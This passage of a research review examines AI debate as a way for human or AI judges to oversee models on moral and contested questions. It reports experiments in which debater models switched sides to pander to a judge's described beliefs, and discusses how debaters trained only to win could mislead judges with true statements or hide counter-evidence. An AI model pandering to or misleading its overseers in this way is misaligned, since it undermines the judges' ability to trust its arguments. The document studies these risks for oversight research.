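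*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between receiving a message and accepting it. Voters can delete a text message, and most do. A debate judge has agreed to read every word before deciding, so judges lack this protection. In this respect, judging is much more like the single open conversation than the eight weeks of ordinary use.

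The sceptics' other point, that people who volunteer for studies may not hold their views firmly, does apply to judges. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have settled opinions about it, and the open conversation had, if anything, less effect on people with stronger views. A judge with lifelong convictions about abortion would probably be harder to persuade. But developers who want fair verdicts will tend to choose judges without such convictions, who are the easiest for a debater to persuade.

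## What experiments on debates over moral and contested questions found

Very few researchers have asked a judge to decide an AI debate about a moral question. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) is the main exception. In other experiments, AI models argued about moral questions without a judge, or people judged debates about claims that are divisive but have known answers.

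### Moral dilemmas before an AI judge

Carro and colleagues began with 300 questions. Most were short moral dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time and needs to pass. Another 50 were opinion questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. The researchers put each question to four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) five times, then reworded it and asked again. They dropped every question on which rewording changed any model's answer, which left 145, and treated the remaining answers as the models' beliefs. The models then debated in pairs, each taking three turns of about 200 words. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, decided which side was right.

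Dropping the unstable questions made it easier to say what each model believed, but probably removed many of the hardest ones. The remaining questions included whether a court judge should take a bribe and whether a student should look up answers during an exam, and a debate can't add much to questions like these.

Before some of the debates, one model read a description of the judge and then chose which side to defend. The researchers wrote each description to clash with that model's beliefs. For example, a model that put duty ahead of revenge might read that the judge was vindictive and approved of vigilantes. The models often switched to the side the judge would favor, but rarely switched without a description. The 2018 proposal lets debaters choose their side so that they don't have to lie, but these models often used that choice to agree with the judge.

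The debaters had instructions to win, so the switching isn't surprising, but debate training also rewards only winning. The experiment can't show whether pandering works, because the described judges didn't exist. Haiku never saw the descriptions and had instructions to be objective.

When the models spoke in turn, the second speaker won far more than half of the 290 debates, the share expected by chance, for five of the six pairs of models. Having the last word probably helps, but the design may have exaggerated the effect. The first speaker chose its side with the fictitious judge in mind, and the second had to take the other side. Whenever the first speaker argued against its own belief to suit that judge, the second speaker defended that belief. If Haiku shared the belief, the second speaker would have tended to win regardless of speaking order.

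Debaters also won more often when they argued for what they believed. This held when both sides spoke at the same time and every model argued both sides of every question, so having the last word can't explain the result. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

I think a simpler explanation is that debaters arguing for their own beliefs were usually arguing for the judge's beliefs too. The four models seem to have agreed on most of these questions, and Haiku, the judge, probably agreed with them because its training was similar.

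Carro and colleagues also had a GPT-5 model compare arguments that a single debater had made for and against its own belief. The model tended to rate the arguments against the belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported. The researchers suggest that lying may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, as it often does in people. Alternatively, a debater on the less popular side may have more to explain.

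If these results hold up, the wording of the judge's instructions could matter a great deal. Models might learn to argue against what they believe if the judge rewards the better argument, or to say what the judge already thinks if the judge rewards the right answer. Haiku's instructions included both the more convincing case and the right answer as criteria.

### Why the verdicts hardly changed

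Haiku judged many debates on each question, with different models arguing and the sides swapped, and it usually gave the same answer. The table shows the average share of verdicts on a question that went to the side Haiku chose more often. This share can't be lower than 50%, and even coin flips would average more than that by chance, so the last column gives the average for coin flips.

| Format | Verdicts per question | Haiku's agreement with itself | Coin-flipper's agreement |
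|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |
| Debate, speaking in turn | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
| Debate, speaking simultaneously | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |

The debaters' skill made some difference. In the simultaneous debates, o3 beat Gemini 2.0 Flash 80% of the time. But every model argued both sides, so if only skill had mattered, each side of a question would have won about half the time. Instead, Haiku chose the same side in about five out of six debates.

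Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's prior beliefs probably played a substantial role. Another possibility is that one side had the better case, as it does on taking bribes. Asking Haiku each question without a debate could help test these explanations, but the researchers don't report doing so, and they list measuring judges' beliefs as future work. If Haiku's answers matched its later verdicts, the debates would have changed almost nothing. If they differed, the debates must have pushed Haiku consistently towards one side, which would suggest that it was responding to the arguments.

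Haiku was least consistent after consultancy. A lone consultant seems to have talked it out of its usual answer more often than debaters with opponents did. People hope that an opponent will protect the judge from one-sided persuasion in this way, but the opponent may protect the judge's prejudices as effectively as its sound opinions.

All of this comes from a single AI judge, and people might behave differently.

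### Models that argue without a judge

In other experiments, AI models discussed moral or political questions with each other. They weren't competing for a verdict, but their behaviour is relevant to anyone who wants to use AI systems as judges.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, used 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They picked the posts on which commenters disagreed most. Models gave a verdict with reasons, read each other's responses and answered again, until they agreed or reached four rounds.

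When two models answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict on only 3.1% of posts when paired with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.6% when paired with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The other two models changed theirs on between 28% and 41% of posts. GPT-4.1's moral opinions seemed less firm when the models answered in turn. If it answered after Claude, the two agreed in the first round on nearly 90% of posts, compared with 66% when neither could see the other's answer. If Claude answered second, they agreed in the first round on only 40%, apparently because Claude disagreed more once it had seen GPT-4.1's verdict.

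Sachdeva and van Nuenen also had another model label the values in each explanation, such as personal autonomy or empathy. When two models first disagreed and later agreed, the overlap between the values they cited rose by 30% to 60%. The models may have been adopting each other's values, or just giving similar reasons because they now agreed on the verdict. The researchers ran each experiment only once, and they note that newer models may behave differently. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) gives AI agents different personas and studies how they persuade each other about moral dilemmas.

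Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, tested newer models on 50 political and social questions. Groups of two or three models discussed each question, with instructions to be friendly, neutral or hostile. The tone greatly affected how much the models said they agreed. They reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of friendly replies, depending on the group, and in 10% to 19% of hostile ones. But the tone had little effect on their conclusions, and in at least 92% of comparisons a model's last answer matched its first.

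Disagreement did sometimes weaken a model's support for its own reasoning. After another model pushed back, Qwen3.8-27B usually went from completely agreeing with its earlier statement to mostly agreeing with it, while keeping its answer. A judge therefore can't infer from a fierce exchange that either debater strongly supports its side, or that either would change its answer if it lost. Qian points out that these results don't show whether the answers were good.

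### Divisive claims that have answers

People have judged AI debates on divisive subjects, but only about claims with known answers. Rahman and colleagues, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics as judges. They judged, for example, whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks. Both debaters were GPT-4o and could cite reliable sources and misinformation, and the judges could question the debaters. The researchers also tested climate claims, but only with AI judges.

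| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped both mainstream judges and sceptics by about seven percentage points. Its advantage over consultancy was large for mainstream judges, mainly because consultancy made their judgments worse. For sceptics, the advantage was small enough to be due to chance.

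Debate helped people on both sides of a political divide, which is encouraging. But the two groups were almost equally accurate before the debates, so there was little difference for debate to reduce. A person's general outlook probably has much more influence on whether they support a helmet law than it had on whether they judged these particular claims correctly.

The debaters' methods may not carry over either. The debaters relied mostly on conflicting evidence and rarely on stories or empathy, and no such evidence exists about how much riders' freedom is worth.

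The results also show how easily researchers could misjudge a method without an answer key. Judges changed their answers in 24% to 28% of debates and in 35% to 38% of consultancies. On a value question, researchers would see only that consultancy changed more minds, and might conclude it was the more informative method. Rahman and colleagues had an answer key, so they could see that mainstream judges went from a right answer to a wrong one in about 23% of consultancies, compared with 9% of debates.

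The same caution applies to AI judges that imitate people. The researchers gave GPT-4o the background and beliefs of each human judge. After debates in which the debaters knew these details, the imitations were right 78.5% of the time and the people 70.1%. However, the imitations matched the answer of the person they were imitating in only about 66% of debates, no better than GPT-4o did without a persona. This kind of disagreement can be an improvement when the claim is factual, but on a value question it would mean that the AI judge had failed to represent the person's priorities.

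### The October 2026 study of human judges

Carro and colleagues' 2026 study deliberately avoided divisive subjects. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten technologies and discoveries, such as supersonic aircraft and 3D-printed organs. The human judges already held their mistaken beliefs, while the researchers assigned mistaken beliefs to the AI judges.

The rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% was measured in 92 of the 507 participants, as the rest were in other conditions. Of those 92, 19 switched to the right answer and four switched to the wrong one. Accuracy among people with a mistaken belief about the general topic rose from 20% to 44%, so most of them were still wrong after the debate.

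The study provides much weaker evidence that people can apply what they learn. Another 89 people read a debate, then answered a question about a different aspect of the same technology, and were right 58.4% of the time. After a correction for the number of tests, the p-value was 1.0, so there is no good evidence that they did better than guessing. Carro and colleagues still suggest that the benefit carried over, because these people did about as well as those who answered the question they had seen debated. But with so few people, the true difference between the groups could be more than ten points in either direction.

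Whether the benefit carries over to related cases matters for value questions too. If a debate has taught a judge something about animal suffering in general, it should affect their verdicts on pigs as well as hens.

Panels did better, although the researchers created the voting panels afterwards by sorting individual judges into 72 groups of three. With majority voting, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debates to 62.5% after them. With more weight given to confident judges, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. In a separate condition, people discussed the debate with each other before giving a final answer. The discussion didn't improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after.

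The results for AI judges were more mixed than the paper's title suggests. Among models with planted beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from about 50% to 60% and GPT-4o from 54% to 61%, but Claude Sonnet 4 didn't improve. None of the three small open models improved significantly. In panels of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, an outvoted judge gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one.

### What researchers could measure without an answer key

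Carro and colleagues say that subjective questions would need different measures, such as bias and fairness, and they plan a separate paper on them. The usual measures all depend on a known answer. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose scoring a method by how much a debater gains from arguing for the truth. If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 when the AI system argues for it, and gives the false answer 0.6 when the system argues for that instead, the score is

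ln 0.8 − ln 0.6 ≈ 0.29.

They prefer this to measuring the judge's accuracy, because a judge who believed everything a mostly honest AI system said would be very accurate without supervising it. But their measure still requires somebody to label the true answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues warn that methods that do well on their benchmark might work only where ground truth exists.

At least four things can be measured without labels, and a bad judge could do well on each of them.

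| Measure | Possible test | Closest evidence so far | Who could pass undeservedly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Repeat the question with new debaters, sides and speaking orders | Haiku's verdicts on 145 questions | A judge who ignores the debate |
| Consistency across equivalent cases | Change only a detail that shouldn't matter | None involving debate | A judge who gives every case the same answer |
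| Change in bias | Measure a recognized bias with and without a debate | Studies of factual beliefs | A judge who guesses what the researchers want |
| Later endorsement | Ask judges weeks later whether they stand by the verdict | None involving debate | A judge who doesn't like admitting mistakes |

Stability has been the easiest to study because an AI judge can hear the same question dozens of times. Nobody seems to have repeated moral debates this way with human judges. Such a study would need a comparison group, because many people change their moral ratings within a week even without a debate.

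The résumé test that Irving and Askell proposed would measure both consistency and a change in bias, but no published study appears to have run it with debates. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) measured a different bias in ordinary conversations with AI. People argued about politics with an AI system, and the gap between their feelings toward the two parties' supporters narrowed more if they argued for their own view than if they had to argue against it. The researchers had predicted the opposite, and their result is a reason not to assume that hearing the other side in a debate reduces a judge's bias.

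Researchers would have to contact the judges again after a few weeks to measure later endorsement. The delay matters because people's confidence right after judging can be misleading. In the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, consultancy raised the judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate. A fair test would also show judges the strongest objections to their verdict before asking whether they still agreed with it.

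Researchers could test how far to trust these measures by first using them on questions with known answers. Carro and colleagues did something like this with confidence. Among people who had just read a debate, 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more. Researchers could also check whether verdicts that stay the same when the debaters and speaking order change are more likely to be right, and whether judges tend to abandon their wrong verdicts after a month. Applying the results to moral questions would still require assuming that moral judgments go wrong in much the same ways as factual ones.

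## What honesty can require of a debater on a value question

Carro and colleagues treated a model as lying when it argued against its own answer to a moral question. That definition depends only on what the speaker believes, while others also depend on what is true. The choice of definition matters because the case for AI debate rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and on value questions it isn't obvious what would count as a lie.

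Philosophers illustrate the difference with Sartre's story *The Wall*. A prisoner tells his captors that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is false and only wants to send them on a pointless search, but the comrade has just moved there, and the captors find him. On the most common account, the prisoner lied, because lying is asserting something you believe to be false, usually in order to deceive. On a stricter account, the statement must also be false, so he only tried to lie.

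Suppose Alice argues that a country should lower its voting age from 18 to 16, and Bob argues that it should stay at 18. On the stricter account, who can lie about this depends on metaethics. If moral statements only express attitudes, neither debater can say anything false about what the voting age should be. If moral realism is right, one of them may be saying something false, but nobody can check which. If error theory is right, both say something false whenever they claim that the country has a duty to choose their option. A rule against false moral claims could therefore forbid claims by neither debater, by one of them without anyone knowing which, or by both.

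The belief account avoids this problem but requires the debater to have a belief. Models often don't have a stable one, as Carro and colleagues found when they reworded their questions. Even if a model always gives the same answer in private, the judge sees only the debate. Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin. The same problem largely applies to a model's beliefs, since Pradhan and colleagues found no sign of them when models argued an assigned side.

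### Chosen and assigned sides

Irving and colleagues give two reasons for letting each debater choose its answer instead of assigning one to fool the judge. That way, developers don't have to define "fooling the judge" in advance, and they aren't explicitly training a model to deceive.

In their own experiments, they still assigned one player to be honest and the other to lie. They thought this was especially useful with human debaters, who may prefer to tell the truth even when lying would win. If the honest player can beat any liar, honesty is the best strategy. Most later experiments have also assigned sides. On the voting age, though, researchers wouldn't know which side to call honest. They could ask human debaters for their opinions in private and have half of them argue the opposite. That would show whether sincere debaters have an advantage, but it wouldn't show whether better answers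 have one.

A debater that chooses its own side may still argue for something it doesn't believe. The models that Carro and colleagues tested often chose the side they expected the judge to favour. When sides are assigned, the judge at least knows that a debater may not believe its conclusion. Assignment might also change what the debater believes, since human debaters sometimes come to believe the side they were given.

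### Company rules applied to advocacy

Anthropic's published guidance for its Claude models distinguishes sincere assertions, in which Claude puts something forward as true in its own voice, from performative ones. An assertion is performative when both sides understand that Claude isn't doing this, as when a user asks for a persuasive essay. The rules against lying apply to sincere assertions.

By this test, an assigned debater's conclusion is performative as long as the judge knows about the assignment. When Alice says the voting age should be 16, the judge learns which side she is arguing but not what she thinks. But if she cites a study of turnout, the judge will assume that the study exists and that she has described it correctly, so the assignment does not excuse her from getting such facts right.

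Alice's moral premises are harder to classify. Suppose she argues that everyone who pays tax should have a vote. She may not believe this, but she can sincerely say that if you think taxpayers should have a vote, you have a reason to lower the voting age. Bob can attack this conditional without knowing what she believes. He can point out that a ten-year-old who buys a toy may pay sales tax, so the premise would also give ten-year-olds the vote. If the judge can't accept that, Alice needs a different premise.

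OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told models not to mislead people by making untrue statements or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. It also told them to argue any side of an issue on request, for example that cities should limit buildings to three storeys. Only an explicit instruction could override the rule against lying. An instruction to win the debate for Alice's side would therefore seem to allow a one-sided case but not an invented study.

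Two other parts of that version fit poorly with debate. OpenAI let developers have a model argue against affirmative action to users who might not know about the instruction. A user who doesn't know can't tell whether the model's claims are performative, so anyone running debates would need to tell the judge more than OpenAI required. OpenAI also wanted models to describe the main perspectives on most moral questions without taking a stance, with exceptions for questions such as whether slavery should be legal. But debate training in its original form produces a model that gives users the answer it would have opened a debate with, so a user who asked about the voting age would get "lower it to 16".

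OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values in October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of them, honesty and transparency, means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). That covers Alice's turnout figures and how sure she is of them, but offers little guidance on her claim that 16-year-olds deserve a vote. The revision probably changes little for debaters, since the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar both philosophically and practically.

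### Five possible rules

Developers could write more specific rules for debaters. The table gives five candidates, with an example of how Alice might break each one.

| Rule | How Alice might break it |
|---|---|
| State no false facts | She cites a study that doesn't exist |
| Don't conceal counter-evidence you know about | She cites a small study that favours her side and leaves out a larger one that doesn't |
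| State your confidence accurately | She says early voting is certain to create a lifelong habit |
| Declare value premises as such | She calls it a fact that taxpayers have a right to vote |
| Make no appeal you wouldn't defend if someone explained it to the judge | She keeps calling 16-year-olds "young workers" because the judge is a trade unionist |

If Alice invents a study, Bob has a good chance of catching it, particularly if he can look it up. The judge probably couldn't catch it alone, since the people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments hardly noticed false claims. The game with the photograph of a cat or a dog suggests a way to enforce a rule against false facts with little checking. If Alice describes a pixel's colour and Bob doesn't use his one chance to reveal it, he concedes that she is right. In the voting-age debate, each side could demand proof of one claim, and the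 judge could accept any factual claim that the opponent left unchallenged while still able to demand proof.

**Concealed evidence.** Bob can tell the judge about the larger study if he knows of it. He often will know, because in self-play he and Alice are copies of the same model. Showing that Alice also knew is harder. Developers could check her search records, but the judge usually couldn't.

Bob's presence also makes it less clear that Alice should have to volunteer the study. Advocates can reasonably leave some of the opposing case to their opponents, especially when speeches have a 150-word limit. A weaker rule would require her to answer truthfully when Bob or the judge asks whether she knows of any evidence against her claim. But if she alone had found the larger study and said no, neither of them would know she was lying.

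Irving and colleagues suggest that when an argument combines several pieces of weak evidence, debaters may have to say how confident they are in each point. An opponent could then attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated their confidence in it. Bob can catch some overstatements with arithmetic. Say Alice's case requires that 16-year-olds know enough about politics, that early voting forms a habit, and that teenagers wouldn't simply copy their parents' votes. If she is 90% confident of each and they are independent, she can be only about 73% confident of all three. If she claims 90% for the whole argument, Bob can show that she is overconfident.

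Self-play allows another check. Alice and Bob are copies of one model, so if they have the same evidence they should give similar probabilities that early voting forms a habit. If Alice says 80% and Bob says 30%, at least one of them is probably misreporting. The judge may not be able to tell which, but developers could ask the model the same question without assigning it a side. This check would miss an error that both copies share.

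It is less clear what 80% confidence in a value claim would mean. Alice could be forecasting that the judge would still agree with her after a month of reflection. Researchers could check some of these forecasts afterwards, though nobody in the debate could. She should present this as a forecast and not tell the judge that they already agree with her deep down. In a passage of the revised Model Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI similarly tells its model not to treat a prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

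**Value premises.** The opponent or an attentive judge can spot an obvious breach, such as calling a right to vote a fact. They are more likely to miss a value premise in a word like "mature". As with "safe", someone had to decide how much maturity was enough, perhaps by choosing a passing score on a reasoning test.

Making debaters declare their main premises before they argue may help. In another experiment by Irving and colleagues, two programs revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to a third program, the judge, which had to identify the digit. The honest debater won 88.9% of the games when the liar had to name a digit in advance, but only 74.4% when the liar could win through any wrong guess by the judge. Similarly, if Alice has to commit to her premise about taxpayers, she can't quietly switch to one about military service when Bob brings up the ten-year-old. The comparison is loose,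 since the digit had a right answer. A debater should also be able to change a premise openly if the opponent gives a good reason.

**Appeals that wouldn't work if explained.** Bob can tell the judge why Alice keeps saying "young workers" and challenge her to defend it. But a debater trained to win will learn to give respectable reasons for almost anything. Alice could reply that having a job is relevant to having a vote, and the judge couldn't tell whether that was why she chose the phrase. It would be more practical to ignore her motive and ask whether her stated reason justifies the emphasis. If only a small minority of 16-year-olds have jobs, it probably doesn't.

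### Misleading with true statements

A debater can follow the rule against stating false facts and still leave the judge with a false belief. Suppose that in the first election after a country lowered its voting age, 64% of 16- and 17-year-olds voted, compared with 56% of those aged 18 to 20. Two elections later, the figures were 48% and 56%. Alice truthfully tells the judge that the youngest voters turned out at a higher rate in the first election. The judge concludes that 16-year-olds are keen voters. If Bob objects, Alice can reply that she never said the higher turnout lasted.

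On both accounts of lying, Alice hasn't lied, because what she said was true and she believed it. Some philosophers think misleading people is less bad than lying to them, partly because the listeners draw the false conclusion themselves. Others see little moral difference. Developers have no reason to be lenient about misleading statements in training, because a debater penalized only for false statements would learn to mislead with true ones. The rule against concealing evidence covers this case, and Bob can enforce it by giving the later figures.

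Word choice can influence the judge without creating any false belief. Alice might call 16-year-olds "young adults" while Bob calls them "children". Both terms are accurate enough, and the judge knows the age in question, but each term makes a different answer feel natural. Bob can't correct Alice's term with a statistic, and his own isn't neutral either. A debate can also influence judges on matters other than the question they are deciding. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct verdict doesn't limit what else a transcript conveys.

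### Whether competition makes the rules unnecessary

Some would say debaters don't need rules because competition already punishes misleading arguments. If Alice quotes only the first election, Bob wins by quoting the third. With written rules, debaters could also learn to accuse each other of breaches instead of discussing the voting age.

This works when the opponent knows what is wrong, has room to explain it and gains by doing so, and when the judge cares about the answer. The turnout figures probably meet these conditions, but "young workers" may not, because the judge might still like the phrase after Bob explains it.

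Even where competition works, a rule can strengthen it by raising the penalty for getting caught. Suppose Alice has a 50% chance of winning honestly. Using the selective turnout figure raises this to 60% if Bob doesn't expose it and lowers it to 20% if he does. The figure therefore improves her overall chances only if the probability of exposure is below 25%. If the judge instead makes her lose outright when Bob exposes it, that threshold falls to about 17%.

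Irving and colleagues want a rule of this kind, under which judges punish misleading behaviour that the opponent exposes, even if the debate then fails to answer the original question. They also want a debater to be able to win by refuting just one of the opponent's arguments. Both rules make sense when the verdict is only a training signal. They would be a poor way to decide the voting age, because Alice's misuse of a turnout figure is no reason to keep 16-year-olds from voting. A judge whose verdict will influence a real decision should therefore record separately who broke the rules and which option has the better case.

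A penalty can't deter a breach that nobody can detect, so a rule that debaters must believe their conclusions would be especially hard to enforce. It could also make training worse, because a model that followed the rule would have to give up arguments that a copy that broke it could use to win, and training would reward the copy.

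## Who should judge, and how should divided verdicts be combined?

Developers can test judges of factual questions, such as how many healthy years a drug adds, on cases with known answers and keep the better ones. On value questions, however, the choice of judge partly determines the answer, as the two helmet judges showed.

AI companies have mostly treated the choice of judges as a matter of recruitment. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, point out that developers have used crowdwork sites such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork to find people to rate AI outputs. They think the question of who gives this feedback deserves much more discussion.

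### Choosing judges without an answer key

The idea of "superjudges" comes from forecasting. In the Good Judgment Project, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found amateurs who for years predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals. Practice and teamwork each improved their forecasts. Brief training in probability still helped ordinary forecasters a year or two later. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* proposes finding, training or assembling good debate judges in the same way.

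Tetlock could identify superforecasters because events showed who had been right, but nobody can score verdicts on helmet laws that way. Irving and Askell would like ways to filter judges without knowing the right answers, such as comparing each judge's verdicts with other judges', but researchers would first have to check any filter on questions with known answers. A judge who passed might be excellent at following arguments about accident figures but no better than anyone else at weighing freedom against safety. A filter that rewards agreement would also remove dissenters, including any who are right.

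A filter can unintentionally change the balance of values among the judges. Suppose 55% of the public supports the helmet law, and 30% of its supporters and 45% of its opponents pass a test of statistical reasoning. Only about 45% of those who pass support the law, so the test has reversed the majority. Developers could correct for this by selecting judges from those who pass so that the judges' values match the public's, but only for the values the developers thought to ask about.

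Training judges carries a similar risk. Trainers can check whether a judge gives the same verdict when the debaters swap places, or can restate each side's case to that side's satisfaction. But they will also pass on their own idea of a good argument, and many would teach judges to discount emotional appeals. Irving and Askell suggest that people may judge calm, factual debates better, but say the reverse could be true. A judge trained to ignore a photograph of a sick child may be ignoring something that matters to the decision.

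The credentials of moral philosophers and policy experts, and the respect of their colleagues, are mainly evidence of knowledge rather than of good judgment. The order in which cases are presented affects philosophers' moral judgments about as much as other people's, and Irving and Askell note that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts. Experts also share the assumptions of their profession, so health economists, who know best how to count healthy years, may be the least likely to question whether to count them.

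Conitzer and colleagues would ideally take account of everyone the AI system affects. A patient waiting for a new hip knows things about pain that no test of reasoning would reveal, but Rawls's conditions would exclude that patient for having something to gain. Including only hip patients, or only the parents of sick children, would all but decide how the health budget is spent. Small children and animals can't judge, so Conitzer and colleagues suggest that other people could represent them, but whoever appoints a representative for hens will influence what the hens are said to want.

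Randomly chosen citizens avoid most of these problems because their use is justified by fairness rather than skill. A random sample still leaves out people who decline to take part and everyone outside the country, and it will include people who can't follow the debate. As a compromise, superjudges could settle the factual cruxes and random citizens the value cruxes, though the two groups would still have to agree on how to classify each crux.

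### When a majority does better than its members

A panel may be good enough even if individual judges aren't. If 101 judges each have a 60% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. This is an example of a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. As long as errors are independent and each judge is right more often than not, adding judges makes the majority more reliable, and a large enough panel is almost never wrong.

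By the same arithmetic, if each judge has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority of 101 will be right about 2% of the time. Developers can use questions with known answers to check whether their judges are right more often than not before enlarging the panel, but without such answers they can't tell whether a larger panel is making the verdicts much better or much worse.

Jury theorems assume that one option is correct independently of how the group decides, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021). A moral realist can accept that assumption. But if the right answer for each judge is whatever that judge would conclude after reflection, the two helmet judges have different right answers, and it makes no sense to ask how often the majority is right. The theorems could still apply to a related question that has a single answer, such as what most of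 the public would conclude about helmets after reflection, but judges would then have to predict other people's conclusions, as with coherent extrapolated volition.

Judges who vote in secret can still make the same mistakes, for the reasons that weakened the ten judges' agreement about hen cages. Suppose that on 80% of questions each judge has a 70% chance of being right, but on the other 20% something misleads them all and each has only a 20% chance. Each judge is right 60% of the time overall. A panel of three is right about 65% of the time and a panel of 101 about 80%, but no panel, however large, can do better than 80%. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a theorem with a similar conclusion, that "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups", and argued that it restores the importance of deliberation and education.

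Debate could raise that 80% limit by exposing whatever misleads the judges, but it could also lower the limit, because a shared transcript influences all of them. If all 101 judges read the same debate and the honest debater missed an important reply, they will all miss it too. It would be safer to hold several debates on the question and give each to different judges.

### Majorities that contradict each other

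A panel can reach an incoherent result even if every member reasons perfectly. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, discuss a court that must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Two of the three judges think the contract was valid, and two think the defendant's behaviour would have broken it, but only one thinks both. A majority therefore accepts each premise, but a majority also rejects the conclusion that follows from them.

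The same thing could happen in a debate about hens. Suppose three judges agree that the government should ban small cages if and only if the cages make hens suffer badly and this suffering matters more than cheap eggs.

| | Do hens suffer badly? | Does it matter more than cheap eggs? | Ban the cages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
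| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The cages stay if the judges vote on the verdict, but they go if the judges vote separately on the factual crux and the value crux and someone draws the conclusion from those two results. The proposal to debate the facts and leave the values to people is a version of the second procedure, so adopting it could change the decision even if it changed nobody's opinion.

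It could even produce a decision that everyone opposes. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that this is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they could bear the loss of pay. They accept each of these points by two votes to one, but each employee doubts a different one, so all three oppose giving up the pay rise.

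List and Pettit proved that changing the voting threshold can't fully solve the problem. No procedure can always give a complete and consistent set of answers if it accepts every consistent combination of individual opinions, gives every person the same influence and treats every proposition in the same way. Something has to give:

- The judges can talk until their opinions fall along a single scale, from left to right. The majority view on every point is then the view of the judge in the middle, which is consistent.
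- One person can have the authority to resolve contradictions.
- The panel can vote only on the premises and accept whatever follows.
- It can require a larger majority. With three propositions, a rule that each needs more than two-thirds support prevents contradictions, but in the hen example the panel would then reach no conclusion about anything.

Voting on the premises seems natural for debate, since debaters already look for cruxes, but judges may disagree about which claims are premises and so about what to vote on first. A judge who is certain that a ban would be wrong may conclude from this that the hens' suffering matters less than they had thought, and reflective equilibrium allows such reasoning. Publishing the votes on each crux alongside the vote on the verdict would help, because readers could at least see any contradiction between them.

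### What a model learns from divided judges

As in the original proposal, a model that predicts human verdicts would judge most of the training debates. Irving and Askell couldn't rule out needing tens of thousands of people to supply those verdicts. If the verdicts aren't labeled by judge, the model has to merge the judges' opinions somehow.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the standard training method, given enough data, ranks options by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. They illustrate the danger with a chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users have well-off parents and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80 of every 100 users find the information a slight nuisance,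 worth −1 each, and the other 20 value it at 20 each. Including it does a net 400 − 80 = 320 points of good, but the chatbot learns to leave it out because it loses the comparison by 80 votes to 20.

No analysis of the same votes could reliably prevent this, because the votes don't record how much anyone cares. Asking people how much they care is risky too, because they can exaggerate, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Even the Borda count can give people a reason to misreport their preferences.

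The Borda count also depends on which options are compared. Suppose 60% of judges prefer a helmet law to free helmets. Then add a third option, free helmets in an ugly colour, which everyone ranks just below ordinary free helmets. The law wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other two. But ordinary free helmets win 40% against the law and 100% against the ugly ones, an average of 70%, so they come first. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, consider this a particular problem for language models, which produce many slightly different versions of the same answer. They describe a correction that gives less weight to near-duplicates, but someone still has to define how similar two answers must be to count as near-duplicates.

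Their survey also covers how a model can learn the opposite ranking even when every judge prefers one answer to another. This can happen because the model has to score all answers with one set of parameters, and the parameters that best fit the rest of the data may get that pair wrong.

Later training can exaggerate whatever the model has learned. If 60% of judges favour the helmet law, the finished system may recommend it almost every time and leave out the view of the other 40%. Halpern and colleagues call this preference collapse. Many developers make it worse by recording only the majority's choice before training, so that a 51–49 split looks the same as a unanimous vote.

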